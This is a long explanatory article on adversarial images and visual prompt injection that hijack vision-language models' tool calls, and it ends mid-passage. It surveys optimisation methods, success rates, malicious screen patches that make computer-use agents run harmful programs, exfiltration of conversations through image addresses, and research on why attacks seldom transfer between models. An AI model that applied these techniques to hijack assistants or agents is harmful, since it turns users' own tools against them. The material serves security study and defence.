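# Adversarial images that hijack a vision-language model's tool use, and whether they transfer between models

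## How an image can steer an assistant that uses tools

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Companies build assistants on such models and connect them to tools such as a calendar, a mailbox or a web browser. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured output with a function name and arguments, which the surrounding software executes. An adversarial image is one altered to make a model behave as an attacker wants. In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that such an image can produce tool calls the user never asked for. They attacked an open model, whose weights the attacker had. The makers of most commercial assistants keep their weights secret, so the risk to those assistants depends largely on whether an image prepared with one model also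 works on another. It may also depend on whether models that write out their reasoning before they act are harder to attack.

### From a scanned invoice to a calendar entry

Suppose a clerk gives an assistant a scanned invoice and asks it to put the payment date in the calendar. The software first builds the model's input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, the conversation so far, the clerk's request and the scan.

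A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, each represented by a list of numbers, so an image has to be converted into the same form. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes how PaliGemma 2, an open model, does this. A separate network, the image encoder, converts the image into lists of numbers and projects them into the space that the language model uses for its tokens. The image and text tokens then form a single sequence. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the general process as encoding, fusion and output generation, and points out that an encoder can carry over weaknesses from its earlier training on images alone.

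The model generates its output from the joined sequence, one token at a time. For the clerk's request, the output is a tool call with the calendar function's name, a title and a date. The calendar has not changed yet. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the model only emits a structured request, and other code runs the operation. The application then sends the result back to the model, which can tell the clerk that the entry is in place. Fu and colleagues, who describe the same arrangement from the attacker's side, write that a program surrounding the model scans the output, executes whatever matches the syntax of a tool call, and hides that part from the user.

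Suppose the sender of the invoice has altered the scan, and the clerk asks only for the total. The model gives the right total but also issues a call to add a calendar entry named "Lunch". The software executes the call because it is well-formed and nothing in it shows whether the clerk's question or the scan caused it. This entry is harmless, but with other tools connected, the same attack could delete calendar events, leak conversations or book hotels, all of which Fu and colleagues name as possible harms.

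The example follows the threat model (the assumptions about who controls what) in *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). The attacker controls only the image. The user's request is trusted, and the attacker cannot change it, the system prompt, the tool descriptions or the chat history. The user also makes a specific request about the image, so the attacker's task has to compete with a legitimate one. Much of the earlier work left this condition out, and the attack is easier when the user has asked for nothing in particular.

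### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and commands apart. A database given a customer's name through a parameterised query stores the name or looks it up, but never executes it, whatever characters it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token from the tokens so far. The developer's rules, the clerk's question and the content of the scan are all in that sequence, and all affect the prediction.

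*ASIDE* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the fact that an ordinary model represents a token with the same numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. It proposes an architecture that rotates the representations of data so that the model can distinguish data from instructions more easily. Developers of existing systems mostly rely on marking outside content with delimiters, role labels, or warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary.

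Experiments on text support the same conclusion. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) measured nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Putting the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's message did not make the models separate them either. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and further training all failed to produce a model that separated them reliably and remained useful.

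Those nine models are old by now, and a model that lacks a boundary does not necessarily obey whatever it reads. Chen and colleagues found that existing vision-language models do not necessarily let text in an image override an explicit request. They suggest that training may have taught models to follow typed instructions more than instructions in images, so that a model treats writing in a scan as something to report on. If so, the protection is a learned tendency, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after an older class of flaw in which a program uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do anything the connected tools allow, and to limit the tools with ordinary code.

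### Perturbations and written text

Attackers alter images in two different ways. One is to add a perturbation, a pattern of pixel changes computed from a model's gradients. The gradient shows how slightly changing the brightness of each pixel in a picture would raise or lower the probability of a given output. This method suits images because brightness varies almost continuously. In text, the attacker has to swap whole words or characters, which makes the search much harder.

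In the general form that Jain and colleagues use, here for one image and one question, the attacker solves a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise over δ: L( F(x + δ, q; θ), y\* ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The original image x is a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ contains one number to add to each value. The text q accompanies the image and includes the user's question. F is the model, θ is its weights, and y\* is the output the attacker wants. The loss L falls as the model comes closer to producing y\*. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the limit on that change. An attacker who only wants the answer to be wrong replaces y\* with the correct output and maximises the loss.

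For a text output, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y\*. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long outputs are harder to produce reliably. A model that samples its output will produce a 30-token string about 21% of the time if each token has a probability of 0.95, and about 74% of the time if each has a probability of 0.99.

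The limit ε is usually written as a fraction over 255, because common image formats store the brightness of red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8, about 3% of the range, so a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. A limit of 16/255 allows twice that. Changes this small are hard to notice, but the attacker can change every value at once, and even a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested a range of limits on LLaVA, an open vision-language model, using images meant to make it produce one fixed sentence in reply to any request. At both 8/255 and 16/255, the images worked on 99% of requests that had not been used to make them, but at 2/255 they never worked.

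Attackers commonly solve the problem by projected gradient descent. This method adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, brings any value that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats. NVIDIA demonstrates it on a photograph of a red traffic light, with the fixed question of whether to stop or go. PaliGemma 2 answers "stop" to the clean photograph. At the fourth step, the model's internal score was still higher for "stop" (13.1) than for "go" (11.8), but by the twentieth it was 5.6 for "stop" and 13.7 for "go". The same method also made the model answer "eject", an output that the designers of a traffic system probably wouldn't have planned for.

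An attacker may control only part of the image, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot. The optimisation then changes only the pixels in that region, often with no limit on how visible the changes are. NVIDIA found that a small shift in position or lighting can stop such patches from working.

The other way to alter an image is to place text in it. Current models read printed words in pictures well, so the attacker doesn't need gradients. The text may be a single small line on a page that otherwise looks normal. It is visible, but a clerk with forty invoices to process may well miss it. Any model that reads English can read an English instruction, whereas a perturbation is fitted to the weights of the model that supplied its gradients. This is a reason to expect written text to work on more models, though a model can read an instruction and still not act on it.

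Attackers can use either method for visual prompt injection, in which an image from an outside source makes a model carry out the attacker's task instead of, or in addition to, the user's.

### Three goals of rising difficulty

The easiest goal for an attacker is to make the model misperceive the picture. In an example from *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), LLaVA captioned a clean image as pasta boiling with garlic and cherry tomatoes. After the image was altered in a way people wouldn't notice, the model described friends gathered around a pizza. Many different captions would achieve this goal, since any caption that mentions a pizza conveys the false content.

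Biasing an answer is harder, because the image has to affect what the model recommends as well as what it describes. The test conversations in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) pair a harmless request about a picture, such as asking for a caption, with a request for advice on which phone or car to buy, or which party to vote for. The attacker still has some latitude, because many different wordings can favour the same brand.

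An attack that needs an exact tool call has almost no room for error. The model must use the tool-call format that its software recognises, choose the right function and fill in the attacker's arguments, even though the user's question makes a different response more likely. One misspelt argument can make the call fail. Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of possible outputs may explain why this is harder than fooling an image classifier. A classifier with K categories has K possible outputs, but a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L possible outputs of length L, which is 10^150 for a vocabulary of 100,000 and a call of 30 tokens. This count exaggerates the difficulty, since very few of those strings are likely from a model that knows the format of its tools, but the attacker still needs every token to be right.

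The ranking reflects how precisely the attacker must control the output, not how much harm the attack does. If the clerk had asked the assistant to pay the invoice, an image that only made the model misread the total would have changed the payment. The attacker would not have needed to trigger the tool call, because the clerk's request would have done so.

### How these attacks differ from jailbreaks

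In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an image to help get content that the developer has trained the model to refuse. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) did this to the open model MiniGPT-4 with a single image perturbed within the limit of 16/255. In the invoice case, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never interact directly with the assistant.

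The difference matters for defence because training a model to refuse dangerous topics doesn't teach it which tool calls its user would object to. Fu and colleagues point out that using tools is normal behaviour for an assistant. Deleting an email is harmful only if the owner wanted to keep it. A jailbreak image also has no honest request to compete with, because the user's text already states the harmful aim, and evaluators often count any reasonable attempt to comply as a success. Bailey and colleagues scored their jailbreaks this way, but required an exact match when an image was meant to make the model output a fixed sentence. A jailbreak that works on many models is therefore weak evidence that an image could dictate a tool call on those models.

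### Access, transfer and success rates

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the target model, the one they want to affect. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one with little or no knowledge, though the attacker may be able to send queries and see the results. For adversarial images, the practical dividing line is access to the weights θ, which the optimisation above needs to compute gradients. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and many products run on open models. With a closed commercial model, outsiders can only send inputs and see outputs.

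Without the weights, an attacker can send the target one altered image after another and revise it according to the replies. The alternative is to prepare the image with a surrogate model, one the attacker can work with freely, and hope that it also works on the target. The surrogate may be a complete vision-language model or only a CLIP encoder, an openly available network that maps images and captions into one shared space. Transfer is success on a target model of an image prepared only with a surrogate model. (Some researchers also use the word for success with a new question on the same model, which Bailey and colleagues call context transferability.)

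Transfer matters because an attacker who posts an image on a public page often cannot know which model will read it. An image that transfers could affect assistants from several companies. Transfer can also help an attacker avoid detection. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and the failures could reveal them early. An attacker who prepares the image on a surrogate model leaves no such record with the target's operator.

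Researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet a study's stated criterion of success. The strictest criterion for tool calls is exact-match success, which requires the target model to issue the attacker's chosen tool call with the chosen arguments. Chen and colleagues apply it to 100 document questions, each paired with a different tool call. They do not count a stated intention to call the tool or program code that would call it, because neither triggers an action. The success rate on the surrogate can poorly predict the rate on the target. Bailey and colleagues prepared images on LLaVA to make the model output a fixed sentence, and those images had a 0% success rate on BLIP-2, another open model.

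## Images built with full access to the model

Researchers first used images to produce unwanted tool calls in 2023. Earlier that year, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had altered images so that a model would output a sentence the attacker chose. Fu and colleagues noted that this attack worked only if the user typed the prompt the attacker had prepared for, and that the odd reply would alert the user. An attacker who posts an image online cannot choose what people will ask about it, so the image has to work with questions the attacker never tried. To go unnoticed, it also has to leave the assistant answering those questions sensibly.

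### A tool call behind an ordinary answer

Fu and colleagues attacked LLaMA Adapter, an open model. They chose five target tool calls and copied the syntax from real systems, including Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and ChatGPT's plugins. The simplest call deleted all the user's email. Two others each sent an email, one with a short greeting and the other with a longer text and a link. A fourth booked a ticket through a long structured request full of brackets and quotation marks. The hardest copied the user's earlier messages into a web address, so the correct output differed between conversations.

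The researchers wanted the model to give its normal answer a and then the tool call t. For each training question q, they computed

−log P(t | q, a, x + δ) − λ₁ log P(a | q, x + δ) + λ₂ ‖δ‖

and minimised the average over all the questions. The term with t falls as the tool call becomes more probable, the term with a keeps the visible reply close to normal, and ‖δ‖ penalises large changes to the picture. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Unlike the limit ε in the general form of the attack, the penalty discourages large changes without capping any single pixel.

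The researchers trained with questions about images in general, written by GPT-4, and roughly 1,800 instructions unrelated to images from Alpaca, a public collection. They tested with 50 new questions about images, written by a volunteer, and 64 unused Alpaca instructions. They counted exact matches and syntax matches, in which the software would have executed the call even if the arguments were wrong. The ranges below cover three base pictures.

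| Tool call | Syntax match, questions about the picture | Exact match, questions about the picture | Exact match, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all email | 90–98% | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short email | 92–100% | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send an email with a link | 86–100% | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a ticket | 0–46% | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Copy the conversation into a web address | 0–34% | 0–10% | 0–8% |

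The paper's abstract gives a success rate of about 98%, which refers to calls in the right syntax. That is close to the results for the three email calls when the user asked about the picture, but far above those for the two harder calls. The success rate also depends on whether a call must have exactly the attacker's arguments. For the email with a link, 86% of the replies on one base picture contained a call that the software would have run, but none of those calls had exactly those arguments.

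These are also the best results from three training runs. Runs that differed only in random seed sometimes produced an almost perfect attack and sometimes failed completely. The researchers argue that an attacker would also keep the best image, which is reasonable if the attacker can test each image on the target. An attacker who has only a surrogate would have to choose an image based on how well it works on the surrogate.

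The altered pictures had a structural similarity to the originals of between 0.87 and 0.94. This measure compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. The researchers say people typically cannot tell two images apart when the score is 0.9 or above.

Three computer science students judged by majority vote whether each reply was natural and reasonable. For questions about the picture, they accepted 48% of the replies to clean images and 37% of the replies to altered ones. For unrelated questions, they accepted 86% and 77%. The attack therefore lowered acceptance by about ten percentage points. Because the model's replies about clean pictures already failed about half the time, a user would have little reason to suspect an attack from a poor answer. The altered replies were still distinguishable in a direct comparison. When the researchers mixed one reply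 to an altered picture with three replies to the clean one, GPT-4 identified the odd one out 83% of the time for questions about the picture, against 25% by chance, but a real user sees only one reply and can't make that comparison.

### Matching a behaviour over many prompts

Bailey and colleagues developed a more general method, which they call Behaviour Matching. The attacker first defines a behaviour B, a rule that gives the desired output for every prompt. For a fixed sentence, B(q) is the same whatever the prompt q. For a leak, B(q) is a tool call that contains q. The attacker then looks for one image x that minimises the total loss over a large set of prompts Q:

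minimise over x: Σ L( F(x, q; θ), B(q) ), summed over all q in Q

Because the same image appears in every term, a pixel change that helps with one prompt but hurts with many others raises the total. The method therefore keeps changes that work for most prompts, including ones outside Q. Finally, it rounds the pixels to whole numbers to produce an ordinary image file.

The researchers tested the method on a version of LLaVA with 13 billion parameters, which combines a CLIP encoder with Meta's Llama 2 language model. For the fixed sentence and the leak, they trained on the Alpaca instructions and tested on 1,000 held-out ones. The fixed sentence directed the user to a website, and with a limit of 32/255 it appeared in reply to every test instruction. The leak was a call to an email tool with the user's text as the message. It succeeded on 96% of instructions at 32/255 and 90% at 16/255. For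 a jailbreak, they trained the image to make the model begin its reply to harmful requests by agreeing. The success rate was 92% at 16/255, compared with 4% for an unaltered picture.

The remaining attack made the model treat a false statement as true, in this case that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome. Writing thousands of correct examples of this behaviour would be difficult, and for most questions the false belief doesn't change the answer. The researchers instead used a variant they call Prompt Matching, which trains the image to make the model respond as it would if the false fact were typed into the prompt. They matched the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which shift slightly even when the final wording doesn't. The model also applied the false fact to related questions, naming the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

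Bailey and colleagues report success rates of at least 80% for all four attacks, but the conditions differed. The false-belief attack reached 85% only when the researchers put no limit on the changes to the image. With changes limited to 32/255, it reached 40%, and at 8/255 only 5%, on a test of 20 questions. The other three attacks exceeded 80% at 16/255.

The leak is the closest of the four to a hijacked tool call. It succeeded 90% of the time, while Fu and colleagues succeeded at most 10% of the time when they copied a conversation into a web address. Their task was harder, because the copied text had to be encoded for a web address and the model had to give a normal answer before the call. In the LLaVA experiment, the call was the whole output, so the user's question went unanswered. The two teams also attacked different models, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.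 Still, it's plausible that keeping the conversation normal makes the attack less likely to succeed.

Bailey and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls only part of the picture. A square in a constant position covering 7% of the pixels produced the fixed sentence in 95% of cases, but the leak in only 4%. Enlarging the square to 100 pixels on each side raised the leak's success rate to 92%. When the square's position varied at random, it had to cover about half the picture to produce the fixed sentence in 98% of cases, and at that size it never produced the leak. Images with a movable square had the advantage of still working after heavy JPEG compression, which many websites apply to uploaded pictures. Recognisable objects and lettering also emerged in these images during training.

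For comparison, the researchers optimised a string of 32 text tokens for the same goals. It produced the fixed sentence 13.5% of the time and never produced the leak.

### New questions to the same model

Training an image on a large and varied set of prompts makes it work with new questions, but an image prepared with a single question often fails on others. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this failure on newer open models. They prepared images with a perturbation limit of 16/255 to produce one of five fixed replies, and required the output to match character for character. On InternVL-2.5, images made by ordinary projected gradient descent worked 93% of the time with the original question, 34% with a rewording of it, and 3.5% with an unrelated question.

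The researchers looked for a cause in the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. During the optimisation, some parts of the model gradually shifted their attention from the text to the image. This shift persisted when an image worked with a new question, but the text had regained its influence when the image failed.

That is a correlation, so they tested it by adding a loss term that penalises the image if the model pays too little attention to it relative to the text. Success with unrelated questions rose to 96% on InternVL-2.5, from under 2% to 66% on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 24% to 67% on LLaVA-1.5. In a test on InternVL-2.5 with one target reply, removing only the attention term from the full method reduced success with unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%. The attack still worked every time with the original question, so the term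 mattered mainly for new questions.

None of the five target replies addressed what the user had asked. An attack that hides a tool call behind a good answer requires the model to still use the question, and strengthening the image's influence at the expense of the text may make that harder. Wang and colleagues did not test tool calls, so how far their result applies to them is uncertain.

### Patches on a computer screen

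In these experiments, the researchers gave the altered image directly to the model. An agent that operates a computer works from screenshots instead, and an attacker usually controls only a small part of the screen. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studies "malicious image patches", altered regions of a screen that make such an agent run the attacker's program.

The experiments used Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment, and agents built on Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision models. Each agent takes a screenshot and passes it to a screen parser, a program that finds buttons and text, draws numbered boxes around them and lists them in words. The software then resizes the picture and gives it to the model with the user's task, the parser's list and a record of earlier steps. The text alone came to about 4,000 tokens for a desktop and 5,200 for a social media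 page. The model replies with a short program that clicks, types or opens files.

This pipeline complicates the attack. Gradients cannot pass through the parser, so the researchers placed the patch where the parser drew no boxes and checked that the altered pixels didn't cause new boxes. They also had to allow for the resizing. The patch covered about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of a desktop background or as the picture in a post on the social network Bluesky.

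The researchers chose two harmful programs, one that exhausted the computer's memory and one that opened a pornographic website. The programs were 33 and 52 tokens long, and an attempt counted as a success only if the model reproduced the program exactly. They tested the agents at different temperatures, which control how random the output is. At 0 the model always chooses the most probable token, and at 1 it samples tokens according to their unadjusted probabilities. The ranges below cover both programs and both kinds of screen.

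| How the patch was prepared | How it was tested | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one screenshot | The same task and screenshot | 100% | 100% |
| One task, one screenshot | New tasks, same screenshot | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One task, one screenshot | Same task, new screenshots | 0% | 0% |
| Twelve tasks, twelve screenshots | New tasks and new screenshots | 100% | 75–90% |
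| Twelve tasks, twelve screenshots | New tasks, new screenshots and a different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

A patch prepared on one screenshot failed completely on others where only the surrounding icons or posts had changed. Preparing it on twelve screenshots removed most of the problem but took more computation, about 20,000 optimisation steps for the desktop compared with 600 or fewer for a single screenshot. However, the new screens were fairly similar to the old ones. No icon covered the patch on the desktop, and the attacker's post always came first on the social network.

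An agent may also encounter a patch partway through a task, when the record of its earlier steps has lengthened the model's input. To test this, the researchers asked an agent to summarise the latest posts on the social network, let it navigate there itself, and then inserted the patch into the screenshot. On new screens, the patch worked in 42% to 67% of attempts at temperature 0 and in 38% to 45% at temperature 1. At the higher temperature, the agent often failed to reach the website.

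Aichberger and colleagues then built a single desktop patch to work on three Llama 3.2 models at once. Two were instruction-tuned, with 11 billion and 90 billion parameters, and the third was an 11-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning. On these three models, the patch worked in more than nine out of ten attempts with new tasks and screenshots, even at temperature 1.

They also tried the patch on the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction training, which they had left out of the optimisation. It did not transfer effectively, although it made the harmful program slightly more probable. The researchers had optimised the patch on the other three models in the same family, including one of the same size and another at the same stage of training. An attacker can therefore cover several open models with one patch, but apparently has to include each of them in the optimisation.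 The researchers list this as one of the two main conditions for success, the other being that the agent encounters the patch.

### From open weights to a product

A company may publish the weights of one model and run the same model, or a closely related one, in its own product. An attacker then has nearly full access to the product's model without having its weights. Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Imprompter* on two chat assistants, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM. They prepared their attacks on the open models Mistral-Nemo and GLM-4-9B, which they assumed were similar to the models behind the products.

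The attacks that reached the products were text strings that looked like nonsense. Each made the assistant put words from the user's conversation into the web address of an image. The application would then request the image, sending those words to the attacker's server. On Mistral-Nemo, the best string for general conversations produced a correctly formed address 90% of the time, and on LeChat it did so in 85% of 98 conversations. The corresponding rates were 90% on GLM-4-9B and 99% on ChatGLM.

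Correctly formatted output did not always contain personal data. The researchers prepared other strings to extract personal data from job and visa applications. On LeChat, one of these produced the correct format every time, and about 70% of the items it leaked were personal data. On ChatGLM, another string produced a correct address in 96% of cases but leaked no personal data, although it had leaked such data on the open model. The researchers suspect that ChatGLM runs a much larger and substantially different model. If so, the required format transferred to that model, but the instruction about what to leak did not.

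A plain English instruction with the same aim also produced a correct address on LeChat in 44% of cases. Optimisation more than doubled that rate and hid the purpose of the text. But because the readable instruction sometimes worked and the optimisation started from ordinary language, the meaning of the words may account for some of the transfer, an advantage that perturbations lack.

Fu and colleagues could not run the same test with images because they found no commercial assistant that accepted images, could open web addresses and had a related open model small enough for their hardware. They instead built their own agent on Google's 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma. Six altered pictures produced correctly formed tool calls in 82% to 88% of attempts, and most of the leaked words came from the conversation. The changes were easier to see than in the 2023 experiment, with structural similarities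 between 0.58 and 0.79. The attack again targeted the model that supplied the gradients, so the product results are evidence about text and only suggestive about images.

Mistral rated the flaw as medium severity and fixed it within four days of the report, in September 2024, by no longer displaying images from outside addresses. This closed the route by which the data left, without changing the model. It would also have stopped an adversarial image that made the model produce the same kind of address.

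### What follows for other models

Experiments with full access to a model show that images can hijack its tool use and that standard optimisation can find them. These experiments are a realistic test for a product that runs on open weights, because an attacker can check each image on the same weights before posting it. A developer who has tried only images made on other models has tested against a much weaker attack.

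The results give reason to suspect that such images also exist for closed models, since nothing in the method depends on the weights being public, but they do not establish that an outsider could find one. Bailey and colleagues trained one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together, and it produced the fixed sentence 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP. Two different models can therefore share a weakness, although the same image never worked on a third model that was not used in the training. They found the shared image because they had gradients from both models. An attacker with gradients from only one cannot tell which of the many images that work on that model, if any, would also work on the other.

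## Why images that dictate an exact output rarely work on another model

In 2024, researchers tested on a large scale whether images made with gradients from open models also work on models the attacker has never used. They tried jailbreaks, which are easier to achieve than exact tool calls, so a failure to transfer would suggest that exact tool calls are unlikely to transfer either.

### Forty models and little transfer

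Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a research collection that pairs a few image encoders with a few language models in many combinations, and the researchers added 18 of their own. This let them check whether an image transfers better between models that share a part. They optimised each image for 50,000 steps to make a model comply with many different harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus graded whether the replies were both harmful and useful, so nonsense did not count as a success.

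The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image jailbroke its own model in fewer than 500 steps, but none transferred to another model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Whether the language model had gone through safety training made no difference.

Attacking several surrogate models at once often improves transfer between image classifiers, so Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked three groups of eight models. The image for each group jailbroke all eight members, even on new requests, but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one. Apparently, so many images work on all eight models that adding surrogates does little to narrow them down to those that would also work on other models.

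The attack partly transferred when the surrogate and the target were almost the same model. The researchers trained four models from identical starting weights, one on a standard dataset and three on that dataset plus additional data. An image made on the first model raised the score for harmful and useful replies on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first model itself. Longer training on the same data also weakened the attack. A model that had gone through the data three times instead of once scored about 40% under attack, not far above its score of about 30% without one.

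One change to the training procedure prevented transfer completely. Some developers train the connector, the small network that converts the image encoder's output into the form the language model uses, by itself before training it together with the language model. An image made on a model without this extra stage had no effect on an otherwise matching model trained with it.

Finally, the researchers attacked eight of these near copies together and tested the resulting image on a ninth. It worked almost as well as a direct attack, except when the ninth was the model with the extra training stage. Outsiders don't have eight near copies of a closed commercial model. But a company that lightly fine-tunes a public model may be more exposed to this attack than it realises, since an attacker can download the original and perhaps several other fine-tuned versions.

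Niu and colleagues had reported more success, claiming that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 jailbroke four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Niu's team counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success and gave no success rates for unaltered images. When Schaeffer's team gave LLaVA the text of one published example without an image, the model gave nearly the same harmful answer. Schaeffer's team largely failed to find transferable images, but they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods and do not claim that such images don't exist.

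### Inputs and representations

These failures are puzzling because perturbed images transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation. An attack can transfer if it changes an input that both models receive in the same form. An attack that changes a model's representations, the numbers the model computes internally, will usually fail on another model unless the two models arrange those numbers similarly.

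They illustrate this with a network that computes its output in two steps:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The function φ turns the input x into a representation of H numbers, and w holds the weight that each number has in the output. A second network uses a different representation and different weights:

f̃(x) = w̃ · φ̃(x), where φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. It cancels out when the two parts are multiplied, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to x changes both outputs equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). These changes are equal for every δ only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which few matrices satisfy.

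For example, one network might represent an input as (3, 1) and use the weights (1, 0), so its output is 3. A second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (1, 3), and uses the weights (0, 1), so the two networks give the same output for every input. An attack that adds (2, 0) to the representation raises the first network's output to 5. In the second network, the same attack changes the representation to (3, 3), and the output stays at 3.

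Gupta and colleagues then ask how much of an attack's effect would carry over if Q were a random rotation or reflection. They assume the attacker uses the most effective δ of a fixed length, which points along w. The share of the effect that carries over is R = cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and Qw. R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average absolute value is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 4,096, a common size in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is 0.012, or about 1% of the original effect. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)·0.1²/2), which is under three in a billion.

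The proof shows that two models can behave identically without sharing this kind of weakness. It doesn't show that real models differ by random rotations, and the researchers acknowledge that these models may differ in other ways.

Applying the argument to images takes a further step, because pixels are an input too. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent an image in the language model's input can take values that no word has. Researchers call such freely adjustable vectors a soft prompt. An outsider normally cannot insert one, but a perturbed image can have the same effect. In the paper's experiments, perturbed images made LLaVA answer in Spanish or French, which it did not do when asked to in text.

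On this view, a perturbation acts on the language model's representations, and its effect depends on the encoder and connector it passes through. Gupta and colleagues compare the perturbation to an implant in a human brain. The comparison's weakness is that two vision-language models share pixels as an input, just as two classifiers do. Without an independent measure of how well two models' representations match, "representation attack" could become a label for any attack that fails to transfer.

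### Testing the explanation

Classifiers offer the cleanest test, because the same networks can be attacked through either the image's pixels or an internal layer. Gupta and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design, differing only in their random seed, to sort small photographs into ten classes. Perturbations of the pixels lost little or no effectiveness when applied to other networks. Perturbations of an internal layer worked just as well on the networks used to make them, but much less well on others. Perturbations of the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks still differed little at that layer.

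The researchers next optimised soft prompts on eight language models and tested each prompt on other models with representations of the same size. The prompts almost never increased harmful output in those other models, although the method was unstable, with success varying between runs even on the original model. The researchers also fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on different datasets and saved 13 versions at different stages. Soft prompts did transfer consistently among these versions.

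The average cosine similarity between representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was above 0.9 between the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. A second measure, CKA, was less informative because it was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. The likely reason, given the mathematical argument, is that CKA compares how each model arranges a set of inputs relative to one another. CKA therefore stays the same when the whole arrangement is rotated, even though such a rotation is enough to defeat the attack.

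Gupta and colleagues returned to the Prismatic collection of vision-language models and attacked 16 of them with text alone. They optimised a nonsensical suffix on two models at a time and tested it on the other 14. The success rate on those 14 ranged from 0% to 100%, and was generally higher when the models shared the same language model. So the earlier failures with images do not mean that Prismatic models resist every transferred attack.

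The researchers also compared the models' representations of the same pictures at different stages. Immediately after the connector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, models with the same language model had similar representations again. When the researchers bypassed the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the jailbreaks transferred. This presumably requires related language models, since soft prompts had failed between unrelated ones. An attacker who can only supply a picture cannot do this, but the experiment suggests the connector is the main obstacle to transfer. That would also explain why a separate training stage for the connector was enough to stop transfer in the 2024 experiments.

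This evidence is better than an analogy, but it comes from a narrow range of models. Schaeffer worked on both papers, and both rely heavily on Prismatic models, which join a separately trained encoder to a language model. According to Gupta and colleagues, most of the largest commercial models learn to process images and text together from the start. Rando and colleagues found that image jailbreaks also transferred poorly between these models, but nobody has shown that mismatched representations are the reason. If representations become more alike as models grow, as some researchers believe, images could transfer more easily.

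The explanation also doesn't rule out all transfer of perturbed images. Images that only change what a model perceives do transfer, even to commercial models. Gupta and colleagues note that the studies that achieved transfer often use recognisable content, aim for generally toxic output, or target a single prompt, and say it's unclear which of these differences matters most.

### Disturbed answers and delivered phrases

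A perturbation may disrupt a model's answer without producing the output the attacker wants, so a study that counts every changed answer as a success would overstate the danger. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) measured the two effects separately.

Liu and Lao chose seven target phrases, including an invitation to visit a website, a request for a card number and a false claim about an election. For each phrase, they optimised one image on each of three sets of surrogates, containing two, three and four small open models. Each image was meant to make every model in its set output the phrase, whatever the user asked. This produced 21 universal images, which did not look like real photographs. To hide the attack in ordinary pictures, they used an existing tool called AnyAttack, which summarises an image with a CLIP encoder and generates a faint perturbation from the summary. They added each perturbation,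 limited to 16/255, to seven pictures, which gave 147 adversarial photos.

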